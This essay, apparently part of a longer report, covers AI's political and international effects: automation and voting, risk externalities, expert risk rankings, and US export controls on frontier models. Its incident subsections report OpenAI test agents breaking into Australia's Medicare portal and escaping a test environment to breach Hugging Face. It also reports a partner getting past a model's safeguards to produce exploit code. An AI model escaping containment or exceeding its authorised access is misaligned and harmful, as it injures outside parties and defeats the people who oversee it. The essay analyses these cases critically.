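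In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggests that the decline of labour unions partly explains why workers hurt by robots turn right, even though left-wing parties usually promise them more money. The later finding that robots reduce union membership is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that stronger unions would have led the same voters to support the left.

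Both studies are about industrial robots, which mostly replace factory workers. Today's AI is better at office work, and office workers differ from factory workers in education, income and the parties they already support. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI therefore may not vote as displaced factory workers did.

### When losses follow ethnic lines

Influential studies have found no link between civil war and inequality among individuals. Every country has frustrated people, so frustration alone can't explain why some countries have civil wars and others don't.

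Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, look instead at inequality between ethnic groups. They suggest that members of a group compare themselves with others, come to resent an unfair gap, and then mobilise through their group, which is easier because they already share an identity.

They estimate each group's income by laying a map of where groups live over a map of economic output. If g is the group's income per head and G the country's average, their measure of inequality is

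inequality = [ln(g/G)]²

Inequality is measured here as the square of the natural logarithm of a group's average income divided by the overall average. The measure is zero for a group at the average, and the same for a group twice as rich as for one half as rich. In the main model for groups of at least half a million people, the odds that a group enters a civil war in a given year are multiplied by e raised to the power of 1.73 times this measure. A group with half the average income has about 2.3 times the odds of a group at the average, and a group with a third of the average income has about eight times the odds. Exclusion from central government separately multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

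Richer groups are also more likely to fight, perhaps because they want to stop paying for everyone else. In the former Yugoslavia, the Slovenes and Croats were much richer than average, and the Albanians of Kosovo were much poorer.

These multipliers apply to a small risk. The full data cover 6,438 group-years between 1991 and 2005 and only 52 outbreaks, fewer than one per hundred group-years, so a few different cases could change the estimates noticeably. The results hold after leaving out groups that were already fighting in 1990, whose wars might have made them poor. But Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such reverse effects, and they infer resentment without measuring it. The link appears only for wars over territory, not for wars over control of the government.

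The finding is relevant to a country where one ethnic region receives all the AI income, or where the rich region wants to secede. It has little bearing on a dispute between programmers and clerks in the same city.

### Surveys that find little reaction

People mostly don't change their politics when they hear about the threat of automation. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people how automation might affect jobs. According to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), this neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor raised support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views against trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation threatened far more jobs.

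Anil Menon and Zhang later gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Those who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for measures such as retraining hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

These experiments are good evidence that information alone does little. But reading about a job loss is very different from losing a job, so they are weak evidence about what people do when their pay stops. Their results are therefore compatible with the studies of robots and voting.

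An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific findings about automation, which reduced their worries but shifted what they wanted from government in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before.

Another experiment found a larger effect. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a research column reposted by Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation leads workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. These workers also plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. The results may differ partly because Zhang asked about trade, immigration and preparing workers, while this study asked about taxes.

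AI may change people's political views even if it doesn't make them more afraid. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

When people do want the government to act, they often prefer protection to compensation. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), described layoffs with various causes to Americans and let them choose between no action, compensation for the workers, and trade barriers. The descriptions sharply raised support for action, and most of the increase went to trade barriers. If a government shares AI's gains through public funds or transfers, many of the people it hopes to satisfy may want their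 jobs back instead.

In the largest of these studies, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) examined why AI has not yet divided voters. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, recording what people said they wanted and whether they signed online petitions. People knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effects on jobs and wanted the government to act. A politician campaigning on AI would therefore find many voters already worried, though parties had not strongly divided over the subject by early 2026.

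### Has AI taken many jobs yet?

The reaction may be mild partly because few people have lost a job to AI so far. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement among workers in general.

AI may not be the whole cause of the gap. Lambert and Schindler point to remote work, which is common in many of the same office jobs. If companies became reluctant to hire beginners because people they rarely meet are hard to train, fewer young workers would be employed in those jobs even without AI. A convincing test would compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

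Wu, writing in September 2026, finds no spike in graduate unemployment. This can be true even if many of the jobs most exposed to AI disappear. If a quarter of young graduates would normally work in those jobs, and 19 percent of the jobs disappear, about five young graduates in a hundred are affected. If four of those five find other work, perhaps at lower pay, unemployment among young graduates rises by only one percentage point.

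A loss of this kind is also unlikely to get past the second step. A graduate who sends out eighty applications and hears nothing back can't tell whether AI, a weak economy or a bad CV was responsible, whereas a dismissed worker knows which company made the decision.

### What people are angry about

People who have opposed AI in 2025 and 2026 have quite different complaints, so a settlement that satisfies some of them may do nothing for the rest.

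Complaints about data centres and electricity have reached governments fastest. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, reported in 2025 that local opposition had helped block $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delay another $46 billion. Neighbours object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland, and fear ordinary customers will pay for the new power lines.

A grievance about a data centre can get a government response in unusually few steps, because the centre has an address and an owner, the people who dislike it live near each other, and a county board can refuse the permit. The Leipzig translator has no such site or owner to oppose, no group of neighbours with the same complaint, and no local board that can block the cause of the loss.

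Higher electricity prices also affect people who live far from any data centre. In November 2025, two Democrats who campaigned on power bills beat Republican incumbents by wide margins in elections to the Georgia commission that sets electricity rates. Data centres were only part of the reason, because Georgians were also paying for a nuclear plant that had run far over budget. Companies can reduce much of this anger by paying for their own power supply.

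Money is less useful against fears about safety, because people who fear a catastrophe may oppose AI even if it makes them richer. In an online poll of 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, 69 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, and 9 percent disagreed. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results in *New Poll* (2026), campaigns for such a ban.

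Another complaint is that a few firms have too much power. In the same poll, 69 percent preferred to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16 percent thought that concentration is natural and that policy should not punish size. The first option combines two policies, so a voter who wants to break up large firms but opposes redistribution would probably choose it too. The poll's headline result, 80 percent to 10, has the same problem because one answer combines human control, child protection, privacy, legal liability and limits on concentrated power.

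The poll accompanies a declaration signed by Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In the poll, 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters chose the 80 percent option. Supporters of both parties can evidently agree that AI companies need restraining, but they have not had to agree on who should pay or who should receive the money.

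The AI industry is organised as well. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new election fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Opponents with more public support but less money may struggle to get the laws they want passed.

Many people worry about losing jobs to AI, but this has so far produced less organised opposition than data centres have. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which fund most of the center's work, do not campaign on AI, so the survey is probably a fairer measure of opinion than a poll from an advocacy group.

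The workers who have won concessions mostly had strong unions before the technology arrived. American video-game performers struck for about eleven months from July 2024, until they won rules on consent and disclosure when companies make digital copies of them. East Coast dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a contract the following February that bars fully automated port equipment. Both groups could stop work that their employers badly needed and couldn't yet automate. Both asked for limits on the technology as well as higher pay, much as the survey evidence suggests they would.

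## Who bears the risks

Dockworkers can strike against automation, and people who live near a data centre can lobby their county board. An American or Chinese developer's AI systems can also harm people in other countries, but those people have no similar way to put pressure on the developer.

Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a new AI system would bring the world benefits worth 100 and expected harm of 150, where expected harm means the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The world would be better off without the system. But the developer's country gets 60 percent of the benefit and suffers 20 percent of the harm. It gains 60 and loses 30, so it goes ahead, even though everyone else gains 40 and loses 120.

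With these shares, the developer's country would accept any expected harm below 300, because 20 percent of 300 is 60. Everyone else would accept the system only if the expected harm were below 50.

If the developer's country had to compensate everyone else, it would bear the full harm of 150 for a gain of 60, so it would stop. The others could also pay it to stop, and any sum between 30 and 80 would leave both sides better off. But compensation requires an authority that the developer's country will obey, and an offer to pay might encourage it to threaten more such projects.

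A company can have worse incentives than its country because it can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $2 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt and other people bear most of the cost.

AI's environmental harm also seems to be unevenly distributed. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) concludes that it falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while the benefits go to a few actors with ample resources. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker base this on a literature review and six interviews, and acknowledge that the harm is hard to quantify, so there are no reliable figures yet for how much each group bears.

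### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

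The direct harm was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's visits to three other websites appeared entirely normal. However, a later timeline showed that before turning to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which runs one of those three sites.

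News of the breach travelled slowly:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, about a day and a half after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
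- Around 19 September, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach.
- On 24 September, the government told the public.

Australia therefore waited 83 days for a warning, including 29 after OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI attributed its delay after discovering the incident to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia was partly at fault because its systems had missed the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

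Australia had little prospect of a legal remedy. Breaking into a computer is a crime there, but such offences usually require intent, which is hard to establish when no person told the agent to break in. In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify victims. They said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

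The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to require AI companies to report breaches, and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties. It will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. The bill is due in 2027, so it probably won't address the June breach.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

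In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had specifically told them to do so, according to The National (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents were probably responsible.

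Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so Hugging Face could in principle sue OpenAI over this harm in an American court, which is easier than pursuing a foreign company. But American law does little to help outsiders learn of such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover them. After Reuters reported a separate incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

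In both cases, AI harmed people who had no say in its development, though neither case shows that the AI did more harm than good overall. OpenAI did not choose to break into anything, but it decided how much to spend on containing and monitoring its agents. The externality model predicts that a developer will spend too little on this when much of the harm from an escape falls on other people. Both incidents fit that prediction, though they could also have happened to a careful company through bad luck. They also hurt OpenAI, which now faces an angry government and probably stricter rules.

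### Who gets the best defences

A country's share of the harm also depends on how well it can defend itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model can find weaknesses in software, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic gave early access to selected defenders, mostly in the United States or allied countries, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The argument for restricting access is that defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Much of the world runs the same operating systems and browsers, so a repair made in California can also protect a bank in Nairobi once the bank installs the update. If every bank and ministry had early access, criminals could get the model much more easily.

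Countries without access can object that a foreign company has decided whom to protect first. Updates to common software don't fix programs that a government has written for itself, and old systems may not get updates at all. The Medicare portal was itself outdated. Countries without access must also trust that nobody with access will exploit a flaw before telling others about it.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department advised them to fix basic security problems first, even though AI was cutting the time attackers need from days to hours.

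That is sensible advice for an agency that has neglected the basics, but it doesn't show that access is worthless. In October 2026 the government had to take several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The following month, Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said the country needed to use AI to find vulnerabilities before others did.

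### What experts fear most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to rank the risks. It surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

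The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and then assuming that governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical safeguards |
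|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These five risks had the highest severity scores, but the scores are too close to rank the risks reliably. "Catastrophe" covers much more than human extinction. More than a million deaths would count, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion (slightly less than 0.1 percent of the world's annual output).

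The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They held developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing them, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged companies that supply computing power and data to be among the least vulnerable and to have comparatively little responsibility.

The people most vulnerable to a risk are often not the ones most responsible for addressing it. Airline passengers, for example, don't inspect the engines. But aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that push manufacturers to protect passengers, and Saeri and colleagues argue that AI mostly lacks these. A developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

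Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages are best read as a measure of concern. The ranking is also weak evidence about priorities in Kinshasa or Dhaka, because 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America.

### Why poorer countries worry about exclusion

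Governments of poorer countries often worry more about being excluded from AI than about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. At the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technologies from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five in 2022. Many had asked who designs AI, who benefits and who bears the risks.

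Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the risks of frontier models are important, but that AI can do harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. A health ministry may reasonably worry more about a chatbot that gives bad advice in the local language than about an experiment in San Francisco.

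Some developing countries have also asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to block their access, Renata Dwan told Goldberg. Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. These countries feared a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any.

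According to Dwan, the 2008 global recession and then Covid set back development, and many governments saw AI as a way to catch up. The Straits Times cites an IMF estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years in the right circumstances. A finance minister can estimate the cost of missing that growth. Since the minister can do very little to make an American laboratory safer, it makes sense to bargain for access even if losing control of AI would be worse.

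Limited expertise probably matters too. Writing from Asia, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) say in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that AI is arriving faster than many countries there can build the capacity to evaluate it. They add that officials are busy keeping up with foreign technology and have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. A government that ranks loss of control low may therefore not have studied it yet.

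The difference between rich and poor countries may be shrinking. Dwan sees growing agreement that governments need to discuss safety, and Gill said that break-ins by AI models had helped prompt the UN and Barbados to organise a summit on safety. The Delphi experts rated the centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits almost as severe as dangerous capabilities.

### Catastrophes that would spare nobody

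Frontier states would also suffer from the worst outcomes, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. Suppose that in a catastrophe the developer's country and the rest of the world would lose everything they have, worth 1,000 and 3,000 respectively. If the system again offers gains of 60 and 40, the developer's country should accept a risk of up to 6 percent (60 divided by 1,000), but everyone else should accept only about 1.3 percent (40 divided by 3,000).

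If the risk is 10 percent, both sides want to stop. If it is 3 percent, they still disagree, because the developer's country gains more relative to what it could lose. Shared danger narrows the conflict of interest, and removes it when the risk is high enough, provided both sides estimate the risk correctly. President Trump has called AI risks a "hoax", and a government that thinks the risk is close to zero will take it for almost any gain.

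Many catastrophes would also hurt some countries much more than others. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people would meet the Delphi study's threshold, but most of the deaths might be in countries with few hospitals. The developer's country would then bear only a small share of the harm, as in the first example.

Rivalry can also lead a frontier state to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the United States believes that China will build a dangerous system anyway, and that American restraint would only reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 8. Restraint would then reduce its expected loss by 20 (2 percent of 1,000) but forfeit the gain of 60, so the United States builds the system. If China reasons the same way, both countries take a risk neither would have accepted if it could have stopped the other.

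## Access to models and chips as a means of pressure

A frontier state that can't persuade its rival to stop can still withhold things the rival needs, and it can do the same to its allies. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks often run through a few central points, and a state that controls one can monitor the people who rely on it or cut them off. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

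### The points of control in AI

AI has at least four such points:

- Chip design. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips.
- Chip manufacture. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build.
- Cloud services. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and rent much of it to others.
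- Models. The leading American developers run their best models on servers they control or rent, so they can refuse a customer at any time.

The United States can put pressure on all four, including those abroad, because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. China can also apply pressure because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in chip-making equipment and many other machines. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earth exports, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

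A model developer can also watch its users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to help detect attacks. This is a sensible precaution, but a French ministry that used Fable 5 would leave a month of its questions with an American company, which an American court might order to hand them over.

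### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected defenders in Project Glasswing could use it.

That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

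Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relates the government's side as David Sacks described it. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He believed the weakness could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and presented the order as a last resort.

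Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws in software. It argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly every new release. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

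Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. If the results are right, the order kept foreigners from using an ability they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

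The order worked quickly as pressure on American companies. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, though it had only been asked to, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

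### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

This was the first known use of export law against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review (2026). Earlier export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips and the machines that make them.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

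Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreigner, whatever their nationality or occupation.

It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. When the nurse sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the provider's servers, and only an answer is sent to Norway. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

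U.S. export rules don't count giving the compiled version of an ordinary program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the argument the government could make that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because foreign developers can copy much of the model's ability by distillation.

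In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which also suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

Four House members, two from each party, also asked Lutnick in a letter whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether he had followed the required procedure (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

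The order was effective despite its weak legal basis, and Anthropic complied within hours. A company that disobeys and loses in court risks severe penalties, so it will usually comply first and argue later.

### Allies ask for access

The order treated Japan and Britain the same as China. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

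European researchers disagreed about what to do. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted Europe to invest jointly in its own models and chips, as it once did in Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Mythos. He preferred contracts for access, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

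The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Delegates discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats said these could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). No European bank had access to Mythos at that point, although security experts feared that criminals could use such a model against banks.

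The argument for the scheme was partly about China, since allies with better models could build stronger cyber defences. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and said the potential of these technologies should be available to all countries (The National, 2026). In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI affects financial stability, productivity and jobs (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

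A list of trusted partners would make access more predictable for the countries on it. It would also give Washington a new way to pressure them, by threatening to remove any that displeased it.

Britain had a similar dispute a few months later. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain had invested heavily in expertise that American companies found useful, but its access to new models still depended on permission from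 Washington.

### Pax Silica

The United States also offers access as a reward. Pax Silica, a group of countries led by the State Department, cooperates on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026). Later members include India, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines.

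The supply chain accord's stated purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure others. The State Department said at the launch that it did not aim to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Members' obligations are still fairly loose. The United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. In the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each keeps its own laws. They also plan five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chain security. The declaration creates no common list of controlled goods and no binding joint export controls on China, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*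 (2026).

In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement that commits them to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

In return, members can hope for investment and a place in the supply chain. Pax Silica aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in March that no licensing requirements were attached. This reversed the policy of the Biden administration, whose AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

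Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access. The June order covered every founding member except the United States, six months after the group's launch. The European Commission still signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on 25 June, while the order was in force. A country that resents its dependence can still join because it expects to do worse outside the group.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

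China has responded with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The organization is based in Shanghai and aims to promote open-source collaboration, narrow the digital divide, and make AI safe and accessible, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

These aims are broad, and Zweifel-Keegan's account mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. The State Department is stricter. According to the Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026), it says countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a "competing vision". Kazakhstan has nevertheless joined both.

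WAICO's members hope for a voice in setting AI standards. China's wider offer to developing countries also includes training and infrastructure (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The research group AidData, cited by the Associated Press, finds that China has given official grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Far fewer countries have joined WAICO, so membership is evidently not a condition for the money.

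Chinese companies also give away models. In the week of WAICO's founding, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 18 of them just to load it. A ministry in Lusaka that wants to run Kimi K3 itself may still have to buy or rent American chips.

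Zweifel-Keegan suggests that China releases models openly partly because it lacks the computing power to serve the world from its own data centres. If so, American chip controls may have encouraged China to release the free models that now compete with American ones.

Open models give China influence, but they are a poor means of pressure. Beijing can stop future releases, but it can't recall a model that another government has already downloaded.

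### The case each government makes

The American case for restricting access rests on security and leakage. A model that can repair a bank's software can also help someone break into it, and a chip sold for research can end up in a weapons laboratory. The San Francisco Declaration warns that hostile actors could gain "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" from stolen technology, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). American officials and companies also accuse China of large-scale distillation. If distillation helps Chinese developers as much as the Institute for Progress calculates, foreign access to the best models does real harm to the United States.

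China rejects the accusation and argues that the United States wants a monopoly. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups around it. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the declaration a politicised blockade in the name of security. Exclusion could slow growth in developing countries that have no part in the dispute.

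Each government's case has some merit, but each acts in ways that weaken its own. Fear of Chinese spies does not easily explain an order that bars British hospitals from using a model, and the State Department's warning against joining rival initiatives supports the charge of exclusion. China's complaint about closed supply chains is hard to reconcile with its own controls on rare earths.

### When pressure works

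Governments cut off access to models and chips either to get the target to do something, such as sign an agreement, or only to keep the technology from it. In the second case, no concession would change their minds.

A country threatened with a cut-off will compare the cost of conceding with the cost of holding out. Suppose losing access to models or chips would cost it $10 billion a month, and the concession would cost it $60 billion. If it can find a substitute in three months, it loses $30 billion by holding out, so it refuses. If it needs two years, it would lose $240 billion, so it gives in. Pressure therefore works best when substitutes take a long time to develop and the demand is modest.

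Even an unused threat to cut off access can encourage customers to seek substitutes. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt expects one cut-off every five years, costing it €50 million each time. Its expected loss is €10 million a year, so it should be willing to pay €3 million a year to keep a second model ready. The bank can't afford to train a rival to Mythos, but a thousand such companies would together expect to lose €10 billion a year. At that scale Kutyniok's plan looks more reasonable, provided the European model is good enough.

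The June order prompted allies to discuss substitutes. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, several reports suggest that it also helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. American executives told Politico that the order might undercut the government's efforts to sell American AI abroad. It is too early to say how many customers changed supplier, and an interruption of less than three weeks may have been too short to make them switch.

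### Chips and encryption

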